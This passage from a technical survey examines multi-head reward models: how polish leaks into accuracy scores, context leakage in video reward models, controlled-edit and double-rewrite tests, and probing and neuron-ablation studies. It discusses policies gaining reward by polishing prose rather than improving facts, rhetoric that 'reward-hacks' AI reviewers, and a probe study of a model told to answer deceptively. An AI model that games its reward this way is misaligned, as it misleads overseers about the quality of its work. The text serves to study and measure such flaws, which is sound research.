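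Zhang and colleagues also tracked five attributes as their policy learned. Only complexity and verbosity rose when the policy trained against an ordinary preference model, but all five rose when it trained against SMORM's preference score. However, they measured the attributes with SMORM's own attribute heads, which share a backbone with the score that the policy was maximising. The first theorem gives reason to expect those scores to rise together whether or not the responses improved.

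The same problem limits the theorem, which concerns predicted attribute scores and not the attributes themselves. Suppose the preference head and the accuracy head both respond to fluency. The fluent answer that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1987 then gets high scores for both preference and accuracy, and the inequality holds even though the date is wrong. The bound is tightest for a reward model with a complete halo, where the attribute heads contain nothing beyond the overall preference, because the remainder and ε are then both zero.

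### Context leakage in video scores

A shared feature vector causes a more specific problem in reward models for video. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes VideoReward, which scores a generated video for visual quality, motion quality and alignment with the text prompt. VideoReward is based on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that processes video and text, and was trained on 182,000 comparisons in which annotators judged pairs of videos on each attribute.

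Reward models of this type usually calculate every score from the final token, which comes after both the video and the prompt. The features at that token mix information about how the video looks with what the user asked for, so the same video can get a different visual-quality score with a different prompt. Liu and colleagues call this context leakage. For example, if the prompt for a sharp, well-lit video of a dog changes from "a dog on a beach" to "a cat on a beach", the text-alignment score should fall, but the visual-quality score should stay the same because the video hasn't changed.

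To keep the prompt from influencing the scores for visual quality and motion quality, VideoReward calculates them at special tokens placed after the video but before the prompt. It calculates the text-alignment score at a token after the prompt. In a language model of this kind, the features at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt can't affect the first two scores. This guarantee is stronger than training alone could provide because it holds whatever weights the model learns.

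The table shows how often the model agreed with human preferences, leaving out ties. The first four rows come from Liu and colleagues' own benchmark of recent video models, and the last from GenAI-Bench, which mostly contains older videos.

| Score | One final token | Separate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 76.31% | 75.66% |
| Motion quality | 72.40% | 74.70% |
| Text alignment | 72.12% | 72.20% |
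| Overall | 73.39% | 73.59% |
| Overall, GenAI-Bench | 70.89% | 72.89% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that separate tokens improve performance, but while motion quality improved by 2.3 points, visual quality got slightly worse and the overall score on their own benchmark barely changed (with ties included, it fell from 61.50% to 61.26%). The improvement on GenAI-Bench is hard to attribute to cleaner visual scores, because they calculated VideoReward's overall score there from text alignment alone.

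Accuracy is a poor measure of this fix. If annotators gave higher visual-quality marks to videos that matched the prompt, a model with access to the prompt would predict their marks better, and removing the leakage would lower its accuracy. The small drop in visual-quality accuracy is consistent with this, but could also be chance. A direct test would score the same videos under several prompts with each version of the model and compare how much the visual-quality score changed. The paper reports no such test, though with separate tokens the score cannot change with the prompt.

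The new token order blocks influence in only one direction. The text-alignment token still comes after the video and both quality tokens, so an attractive video can get a higher alignment score than it deserves, much as polish can raise an accuracy score. The motion token comes after the visual-quality token and can draw on it, and both depend on the same video features. Training is also still shared, so errors in text alignment change the weights that produce the visual features.

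Token order can't correct the labels either. The same annotators judged all three attributes with the prompt in front of them. VideoReward can't reproduce a halo that depends on the specific prompt, but it can learn any average preference the halo created, such as higher visual-quality scores for the kinds of scene that video generators usually get right.

The method has a more basic limitation for written answers. Visual quality can be judged without the prompt, so a developer can put the prompt where the visual score can't depend on it. But an accuracy head has to process the sentence that contains the date, so the developer can't hide that sentence's fluency from it in the same way.

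## Testing the heads with controlled edits

An accuracy head has to process the prose along with the facts, but a developer can measure how much the prose affects its score by improving the writing, leaving the facts unchanged and comparing the scores. The same method works for human raters, but it costs far less with a reward model, which can score thousands of versions in minutes and normally gives the same text the same score every time.

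### From paired answers to a table of effects

The developer first chooses attributes that can change separately and defines each in writing. Accuracy and polish are suitable if accuracy means the factual claims are true and polish means the prose reads well. Accuracy and overall helpfulness are unsuitable because they overlap too much.

Next, the developer writes four answers to each prompt: accurate and polished, accurate and plain, wrong and polished, wrong and plain. For the Berlin Wall question, the date is 1989 in the accurate pair and 1987 in the wrong pair, and every other claim stays the same. The errors should vary in difficulty, since a head that detects this one may miss an obscure date. Searching a dataset such as HelpSteer2 for responses with the same correctness rating but different coherence ratings takes less work, but those pairs will differ in other ways too, and any halo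 in the ratings will affect which pairs look matched.

Someone who doesn't know the purpose of each edit then checks whether the intended attribute changed and whether anything else did. The developer drops the pairs that fail, runs the rest through the reward model, and records every head's score for every version.

Suppose an invented accuracy head gives these average scores:

| | Polished | Plain | Effect of polish |
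|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Effect of accuracy | 0.9 | 1.1 | |

Correcting the date raises the score by 1.0 on average, and polishing the prose raises it by 0.6, or 60% as much. Polish helps wrong answers more than accurate ones, so a developer who tested only accurate answers would have estimated the leakage at only 0.5.

To compare heads, the developer divides each effect by the standard deviation of that head's scores on a fixed sample of ordinary outputs. Let this be 0.8 for the accuracy head and 0.5 for a clarity head, and suppose the clarity score rises by 0.8 with polish and by 0.05 with accuracy. The table of effects is then:

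| Edit | Accuracy head | Clarity head |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date corrected | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Prose polished | 0.75 | 1.60 |

The 0.75 is leakage from polish into accuracy, and the 0.10 is the much smaller leakage from accuracy into polish. Hu and colleagues produced a table of this kind for AI judges by editing summaries.

The developer should check the spread of the effects as well as their average, because a head that rewards polish in history answers and penalises it in mathematics could have an average effect of zero. The test also needs more pairs when the spread is larger. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 units across pairs, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 units.

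### Sensitivity to facts

To pass the test, the accuracy score must change when the facts change, as well as having a polish effect of zero when only the prose changes. A head that gave every answer 3.0 would have no leakage, but it would be useless.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues measured the invariance and sensitivity of AI judges. They define invariance as the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity as the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, but each would score 0.5 if the two numbers were averaged, so they report the numbers separately.

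Chen and colleagues' judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim by removing "may" or adding "substantially". The harmless edits changed tone, formatting or the order of clauses. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and three people decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original, without knowing which was which. They kept 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones.

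Chen and colleagues then tested seven judges from seven vendors. Each judge gave a single grade, so this did not test separate heads. The researchers converted the grades to verdicts using a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. On average, invariance was 0.945 but sensitivity was only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.093.

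Sensitivity was 0.383 for changes of scope and 0.262 for changes of strength, a gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). All seven judges were more sensitive to changes of scope. The gap is between two kinds of overclaiming, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of polish. But it matters for testing an accuracy head, because a rewrite that sounds more confident often drops a hedge. Removing a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time, compared with 5.5% for harmless edits.

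The cut-off probably makes the judges look less sensitive than they are, because a grade can change without crossing it. A developer testing a head can avoid this by using the score itself instead of a cut-off.

### Crossing style with correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a larger version of the two-by-two test. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. Each one comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Three styles of right answer and three of wrong answer make nine pairings:

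- In the three easy pairings, the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- In the three normal pairings, both answers have the same style.
- In the three hard pairings, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model relying on length or Markdown should do well on the easy pairings and badly on the hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model that newer ones have since replaced, shows this pattern. It had the best average of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested. It chose the right answer in 89.0% of easy pairings, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

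One of their examples shows both kinds of failure. A reward model gave an overall score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version then raised the score by 0.19.

Most of the models in this study produce one score, but Nemotron-4-340B-Reward produces several, including correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues plotted these two scores for the concise and detailed plain-text responses. The correctness score separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety category, where the wrong response often gave harmful information and the right one refused. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

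The overlap doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the model struggles to disentangle correctness from other factors, because a correctness head that couldn't check a proof would produce the same overlap. Finding leakage requires comparing the correctness scores of the same answer written in different styles. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of their jointly trained model comes close to this comparison.

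Counting how often a head scores the right answer higher can also hide leakage. The hypothetical accuracy head gives accurate, plain answers 3.1 and wrong, polished ones 2.7, so it would usually score the right answer higher even in the hard pairings. A policy trained on that head would still gain 0.6 by polishing its prose. Anyone using this benchmark on a multi-head model should therefore keep all the scores and calculate the effects from them.

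The crossed design makes it harder to identify the preferred response by style alone. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length and punctuation, and these identified the preferred response in 54.7% of pairs from RM-Bench, compared with 62.4% from RewardBench. However, the differently styled versions also differ in content. In the chat category, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so the concise answers must leave out many claims that could legitimately affect an accuracy head's score.

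### Coherence and correctness

Coherence is harder than polish to separate from correctness, because correct reasoning is usually coherent. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that give a mathematical solution a single score for how likely it is to be correct. They removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or changed its numbers, and left the solution unchanged. Removing the question generally changed the scores least.

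They also used the altered inputs for best-of-n selection. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose from 16 solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model chose from eight.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
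| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Without the question, selection kept about 80% of its benefit for Skywork and 70% for Llama. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend more on consistency than on correctness. The models can score a solution fairly well without the problem it is meant to solve, so a coherent solution to a misread problem could get a high score.

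But the experiment supports less than the title suggests. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a model could check much of the arithmetic without the question. Changing a number in the question can also make a correct solution wrong, and then the score should change. The best evidence for the title's claim is that scores changed most when Xu and colleagues removed all the working and left only the final answer, which was just as correct as before. But the models had learned from full solutions, and a bare answer may have been too unfamiliar for them to score sensibly. Testing a correctness head requires comparing a coherent wrong solution with an equally coherent right one, and none of these edits provided that comparison.

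### Rewriting twice

Writing thousands of edits by hand is slow, so most researchers ask a language model to do it. Srivastava and colleagues point out that these rewrites only approximate the ideal edit, which changes one attribute and leaves everything else the same. For example, GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when asked to change something else.

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), compensates for these side effects by rewriting each output twice. To measure the effect of polish on a polished answer, the language model first makes the answer plain, then polishes the plain version. The developer compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. For a plain answer, the model polishes first, then makes the polished version plain.

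The reason this works is easy to see if we write the score as s(w) + u, where w is 1 for polished and 0 for plain, and u is the contribution of everything the rewriter changes by accident. Comparing a polished original with its plain rewrite gives

s(1) − s(0) + u_original − u_rewrite

which includes the effect of the accidental changes. Comparing the two rewrites gives

s(1) − s(0) + u_second rewrite − u_first rewrite

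and the last two terms cancel on average if both rewrites have the same kinds of side effect.

In the researchers' experiment with film reviews that began with a vowel and contained typos, one original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When it restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

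The cancellation assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. The first assumption could easily fail in a test of accuracy. Suppose the language model corrects the Berlin Wall date whenever it polishes an answer but never when it makes one plainer. If the original is plain and wrong, both rewrites have the right date and the comparison is fair. If the original is polished and wrong, the plain rewrite keeps the wrong date, 1987, while the polished one corrects it to 1989, so the benefit of the correct date counts as an effect of polish. Someone therefore still has to check the facts in both rewrites.

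RATE's causal estimates for length, complexity and sentiment differed from naive comparisons of average scores. For example, NCSOFT designed a single-score model to correct several biases in an earlier single-score model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to RATE, the correction reduced the effect of length by less than the naive comparison suggested, and the new model may penalise complexity. A developer who relied on average scores could therefore overestimate how well a fix worked and miss a new problem it caused.

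Reber and colleagues also tested ArmoRM, but they used its overall reward, not its 19 separate scores. Recording all 19 scores would extend the method to every head without any more rewriting.

### Opposite edits and several scores

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, come closer to a full table of effects. They had two language models rewrite 120 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, taking each paper in opposite directions on six aspects of rhetoric. For example, one version emphasised a paper's favourable comparisons and another played them down. Five AI reviewers then scored every version for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. The reviewers were prompted judges rather than reward-model heads, but the experiment addresses the same question.

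Emphasising the evidence raised the overall score by an average of 0.29 points on a scale up to 10, and playing it down lowered the score by 0.30. The difference between the two versions was larger in the scores for contribution and soundness than in the score for presentation, so the changes in rhetoric affected the judgment of the science more than that of the writing. A stricter prompt told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered overall scores by 1.36 points but didn't consistently reduce the effect of rhetoric.

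The opposite edits serve much the same purpose as rewriting twice. More formal technical language raised the overall score by 0.14, but plainer language also raised it, by 0.03. Comparing only the formal version with the original would have overstated the effect of formality, because rewriting in either direction seems to have raised the score.

Some of this may not be leakage, because the rewriters could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and Li and colleagues didn't require each sentence to keep exactly the same meaning. A bolder statement of what the evidence shows may be a different scientific claim, which a reviewer should assess differently.

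### Ways the test goes wrong

Edits that change two attributes are the most common danger. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences harmlessly, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In 67.4% of the first batch, most annotators thought the meaning had changed. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

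Formatting is easier to isolate. *SteerRM* (2026) describes pairs in which a model writes a Markdown response and then removes only the markup, with an automatic check for leftover symbols. A manual check of 50 random pairs found no change in meaning, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of faulty pairs could still be as high as 6%. If 6% of the polishing edits in the invented example also corrected an error worth 1.25 units, they would add 0.075 units to the apparent effect of polish, so a measured leak smaller than that could come entirely from faulty pairs.

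Some attributes overlap by definition, so better editing can't separate them. Even after filtering, one of Chen and colleagues' three annotators judged that a more precise description changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit that added length, so their invariance figure doesn't cover edits that add precision. A developer has to decide whether added detail counts towards accuracy before calling its effect leakage.

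Unnatural text can also distort the results. When Reber and colleagues requested a negative rewrite of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A lower score for this sentence could be due to its oddness rather than its sentiment. Including rewrites that leave both attributes unchanged gives a rough estimate of how much the rewriting itself affects scores.

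A control rewrite that doesn't target the behaviour is especially important when the developer selects outputs by their scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests whether a reward model responds to a behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response in a pair and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the first score rises and the second falls, it treats this as stronger evidence than either change alone. But a control rewrite would also tend to raise unusually low scores and lower unusually high ones, because it would remove some of what made them extreme.

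Finally, reward models use different scales, so raw effects are hard to compare. The typos in the vowel example lowered FsfairX's score by two points, while ArmoRM's overall score for an answer about computer drives rose from 0.13 to 0.17 when GPT-4o made it longer. The second change is large for ArmoRM, whose scores usually differ by only a few hundredths. Effects can also differ in direction between models. For example, *reward-lens* (2026) found that ArmoRM rewards confidence and formatting, whereas a single-score Skywork model penalises both.

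Dividing the effect by the standard deviation of the head's scores helps, but the result depends on the sample. Suppose the invented accuracy head's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 across outputs from many models, but only 0.4 across the outputs of one strong policy, which are nearly all accurate. The same 0.6-point effect of polish is 0.75 standard deviations in the first sample and 1.5 in the second. The second figure is more relevant to a developer choosing among that policy's outputs, because polish will have more influence on which one is chosen.

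## Probing what the heads and the backbone encode

Controlled edits can show that an accuracy score rises with polish, but they can't show why. The backbone may not separate accuracy from polish, in which case no linear head could avoid the leak. Or the backbone may separate them well, and the head may have learned to use polish anyway. A developer can investigate this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the backbone's features.

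### How a probe works

To find out whether a backbone encodes accuracy, the developer collects answers of known accuracy, runs them through the frozen reward model and saves the features f. The probe then estimates the probability that an answer is accurate as

σ(v·f + c)

where v is a list of weights, c is a constant and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts only v and c. If the probe does well on new answers, the features contain something that goes with accuracy in those answers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work by Alain and Bengio from 2017, which used such classifiers to compare the layers of a network, as an influential early example.

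A linear probe has to be tested on answers it wasn't trained on, because ArmoRM's backbone supplies 4,096 features, and a linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, for up to about 4,000 answers.

Even a probe that succeeds on new answers may be relying on a superficial cue. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on a language model's features predicted whether the model was about to solve a programming task. Given one success and one failure, the probe would rank the success higher 88% of the time, but ranking by prompt length alone would do so 66% of the time. The equivalent check for an accuracy probe is to compare it with a classifier given only the length and polish of each answer. The four versions of each answer from the editing test allow a stricter check. If a probe trained on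 ordinary answers rates the wrong, polished version above the accurate, plain one, it has probably learned to detect polish.

### Information that the head does not use

A successful probe doesn't show that the reward head uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the backbone supplies accuracy a and polish b as separate features, and the accuracy head returns 0.2a + 0.8b. A probe could detect accuracy perfectly even though four fifths of the head's weight is on polish.

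*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) measured the gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses, in a language model, Gemma-2-9B, told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers broke the model's features into thousands of smaller components and ranked these by their weight in a truth-detecting probe and by the model's sensitivity to them when it answered. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked highly in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for components that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the researchers ranked components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe was therefore only a weak guide to what the model used.

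A failed probe is inconclusive too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a study of language models in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, three methods failed to find the answer in the model's features, yet the same features could steer its output. The features may encode the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. That matters less for a linear head on the final features, because the head can't recover the information either.

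In a reward model with linear heads, shifting the features by d changes a head's score by exactly w·d, where w is the head's weights. Using a probe's weights v as d can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the two features are a + b and b, where a is accuracy and b is polish. The probe that recovers accuracy has weights (1, −1), since subtracting the second feature cancels the polish. A clarity head with weights (0, 1) returns b, so accuracy doesn't leak into it. The cosine between the two sets of weights is −0.71, which wrongly suggests that accuracy lowers the clarity score. Raising accuracy by one with polish fixed moves the features by (1, 0), which leaves the clarity score unchanged.

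The remedy is to find d from controlled edits by subtracting the features of one version from those of the other. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the probe's weights. Without a penalty on large weights, a probe tends to favour directions that fail when researchers intervene on them, partly because sampling noise makes even an unused direction look slightly related to the target.

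### Probing six attributes

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that probes frozen reward models for six attributes. The harmlessness labels come from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for the other five attributes come from HelpSteer. Each attribute has about 10,000 to 15,000 training responses and 1,000 test responses. The easy version has two labels, such as incorrect and correct, and the hard version adds a third in between.

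The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, for one of the strongest reward models (GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B) and for the language model it was built on.

| Attribute | Easy, reward model | Easy, base model | Hard, reward model | Hard, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 75.6 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 66.3 | 71.8 | 64.1 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 46.5 |
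| Coherence | 69.9 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 89.1 | 59.6 | 56.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 63.0 | 61.9 |
| Average | 79.6 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 62.0 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, but that none does well on every attribute. The gain from preference training is large only for harmlessness. On the easy version, the other attributes improved by 2.0 to 4.8 points, so most of what the probes detected was already in the base model. (One sentence in the paper says that the base models had preference training too, but the discussion of the results treats them as untrained.)

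Some scores suggest that the probes learned very little. RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-2B have different backbones, yet both scored 74.5% for correctness and 90.9% for complexity on the easy version, and 38.2% for complexity on the hard one. Probes that gave every response the same label would produce matches like these. If 74.5% is the share of the more common correctness label, then none of the 16 models in the main results did better on correctness than always guessing that label. Each probe received only roughly 80 to 115 small updates, so a low score may reflect too little training rather than missing information.

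Five of MRMBench's six probes learn to predict HelpSteer ratings, so they inherit any halo in those ratings, which better training would not remove. Correctness and coherence ratings are closely correlated in HelpSteer, so a correctness probe that detected only good writing could still do fairly well. MRMBench also tests each probe only on its own attribute, so it can't measure leakage from one attribute to another.

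The probe's accuracy seems to predict how good a policy will be. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two base models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and then trained the same policy against each with PPO. For every attribute, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained policy beat its starting point on that attribute. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench.

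These correlations are less specific than they look, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how much data they had, and more data probably improved everything. The accuracy of a correctness probe could predict a policy's correctness merely because both rise with the amount of data. A better test would use reward models that are strong on one attribute and weak on another.

Huo and colleagues also propose a method for identifying the attributes behind a particular reward. They group responses by attribute label, find the centre of each group's features, and measure how far a new response lies from each centre. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that attribute. But the calculation leaves out the reward head's weights, so every distance would stay the same even if a developer replaced the head with one that scores only length. The method is more convincing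 for flagging unfamiliar responses. Dropping responses that were far from every centre during PPO raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while dropping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### Switching off neurons

Researchers have to change something inside a model to find out what it uses. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) does this with 54 small reward models. These cover three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with each size trained separately on helpfulness preferences, on harmlessness preferences and on both, using three random seeds. Every model has a single score, including those trained on both kinds of data, so the study concerns competition within one score rather than leakage between separate heads.

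The mixed models often did worse than the better of the two specialists. To measure this, Tanwar and Atanasova took all the cases that at least one specialist got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This retention score averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It ranged from 0.24 on a set of adversarial instructions to 0.96 on ordinary chat comparisons.

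Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons behind each behaviour. In each specialist, they set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The harmlessness-trained models lost about 12 points of accuracy on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpfulness-trained models lost about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that these neurons support one objective and often suppress the other.

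The results for individual tasks suggest a simpler explanation. The table gives accuracy in percent on three of them. XSTest contains unsafe requests and safe ones that sound dangerous.

| Correct choice | Harmlessness-trained | Neurons off | Helpfulness-trained | Neurons off | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 96 | 72 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| Refuse an unsafe XSTest request | 99 | 71 | 12 | 27 | 86 |
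| Answer a safe XSTest request | 6 | 33 | 91 | 70 | 64 |

The harmlessness-trained models preferred nearly every refusal, and the helpfulness-trained models preferred nearly every answer. Switching off the selected neurons moved accuracy closer to 50% on all eight harmlessness tasks, whether it had been above or below. Any damage that made the scores more random would do the same. Accuracy on dangerous requests rose from 0% to 14%, but noise alone could explain this, because a model that is almost always wrong improves when its choices become more random. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the scores moved towards zero. Switching off random neurons had less effect, so the selected neurons do contribute to the score, but the evidence that they oppose the other objective is weak.

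The mixed models look better in the same table than their retention scores suggest. Averaged over the two halves of XSTest, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 52% for the harmlessness-trained models and 51% for the helpfulness-trained ones. Mixed training taught them something about when to refuse that neither specialist had learned. The retention score doesn't reflect this gain because the two specialists make opposite choices on nearly every pair, so one or the other is right each time and the score is just the mixed model's accuracy.

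About half of the neurons in the two specialists' combined lists appeared on both lists, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons lowered the mixed models' scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons unique to one list lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. Part of this difference comes from size, since an overlap of one half makes the shared group about twice as large as either unique group.

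Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a result +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks the average score was −0.500, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. If every copy had some effect, the changes were opposite in three cases out of four. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.039, so the evidence of conflict is confined to harmlessness.

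Shared neurons of this kind need not cause leakage in a multi-head model. Suppose one feature tracks how strongly a response refuses. A model with a single score has to give that feature one net weight, and the helpfulness and harmlessness data will push that weight in opposite directions. With separate heads, the harmlessness head can give the feature a positive weight and the helpfulness head a negative one, and both weights can be correct. Whether sharing does harm depends on what each attribute is supposed to measure.

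### Comparing ArmoRM with a single-score model

ArmoRM does have separate heads. *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, includes a comparison of ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model of the same size. Both have 32 layers, each with two parts that add something to the features. The final score is therefore a sum:

r = w·(starting features) + Σ w·(what each part adds) + constant

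The paper lists the ten model parts that contribute most to the score for each of four kinds of RewardBench pair, chosen to test helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Any two lists share at least nine parts in Skywork, a single-score model, and six to eight in ArmoRM, a multi-head model. The paper concludes that Skywork uses the same parts for every attribute, while ArmoRM uses more specialised ones.

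The comparison doesn't show that ArmoRM's correctness and verbosity heads draw on different parts of the backbone. By default, the software represents ArmoRM by the average of its 19 heads, so the lists describe how one averaged score responds to different kinds of text. The two models also differ in their training data and base model. Comparing ArmoRM with the single-score model from which it took its backbone would be fairer. That backbone stayed frozen, so every part adds the same thing to the features in both models, and only w differs.

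A large contribution from one part of the network also doesn't mean that the score depends on that part. For one pair of each kind, the software replaced each part's activations with those from the rejected response and measured the change in score. The size of this change had an average rank correlation with the size of the contribution of −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, one half of the last layer contributed most but had almost no effect when replaced, while the same half of the first layer had the largest effect. Some of this is expected, because everything later in the network depends on the first layer. The numbers are rough because they come from a single pair per attribute, but they are enough to show that ranking parts by contribution can't substitute for measuring what happens when their activations are replaced.

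The library also extracts a direction for a concept, such as confidence, by comparing the features of contrasting texts. Adding the confidence direction to Skywork's features raised its score by 0.77 per unit, and the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. These concepts are near opposites, so the two directions probably share something else, such as length or a more careful style. *BiasReducer* (2026) warns about the same problem in reward models generally, because when one response is both longer and more confident than another, the difference between their features reflects both qualities.

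### Is the backbone to blame?

Suppose an audit of ArmoRM finds that its helpfulness and correctness scores are almost perfectly correlated, although the two heads' weights are nearly perpendicular. Neither finding supports the conclusion that the heads are fine and the backbone has merged the two attributes.

Nearly perpendicular weights are to be expected with 4,096 features, because the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Heads can also have nearly perpendicular weights while relying on the same information. For example, if three independent features have variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, heads with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.92, because the feature they share supplies most of the variation and the other two add little despite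 their large weights.

The high correlation may come from the labels. In HelpSteer, which supplied the ratings for both heads, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.85. The heads' predictions can be more highly correlated than the labels, since the heads can't predict random errors in the ratings. If a tenth of the variance in each rating were independent noise, heads that predicted everything else perfectly would have a correlation of 0.85/0.9 = 0.94. A backbone that encoded both attributes perfectly could therefore produce a correlation this high.

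Probing for the heads' own scores wouldn't show what the heads measure. Wang and colleagues describe the fitting of ArmoRM's heads as linear probing, and each head is a linear probe trained on ratings. A new probe that predicts from the same features whether the correctness score is high or low only has to recover the head's weights, so it should succeed whatever the head measures.

If, say, the safety head were better than the helpfulness head at choosing the more helpful of two responses with similar ratings on everything else, that would not be decisive either. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, each head's accuracy has a standard error of about three points, so a small lead could be chance. ArmoRM's heads also learned from different amounts of data, about 35,000 rated responses for the HelpSteer heads and about 240,000 for the UltraFeedback heads, so an UltraFeedback head might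 do better only because it is a less noisy measure of general quality.

ArmoRM allows a cleaner comparison. Its correctness head was trained on HelpSteer's human ratings, and its truthfulness head on GPT-4's UltraFeedback ratings. Wang and colleagues kept these similar attributes separate because the raters and rubrics differed. Both heads use the same frozen backbone features, so if polishing an answer without changing its facts raises one score much more than the other, relative to the usual spread of each head's scores, the difference must come from the ratings, the definitions or the responses the heads learned from.

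A developer can test the backbone more directly by freezing it and fitting a new accuracy head to its features, using fact-checked answers in which accuracy and polish are unrelated. If the old head learned the leak from biased raters, the new head won't have it. If the backbone supplies only a mixture of accuracy and polish, the new head will leak as before. None of these studies ran this test on a reward model. The test requires enough checked answers to fit thousands of weights without overfitting, and controlled edits to measure the new head's leakage. If the leak remains, the backbone may still encode accuracy in a form that a linear head can't use, so the developer should try a larger head before retraining the backbone.

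## Ways to reduce leakage and what each costs

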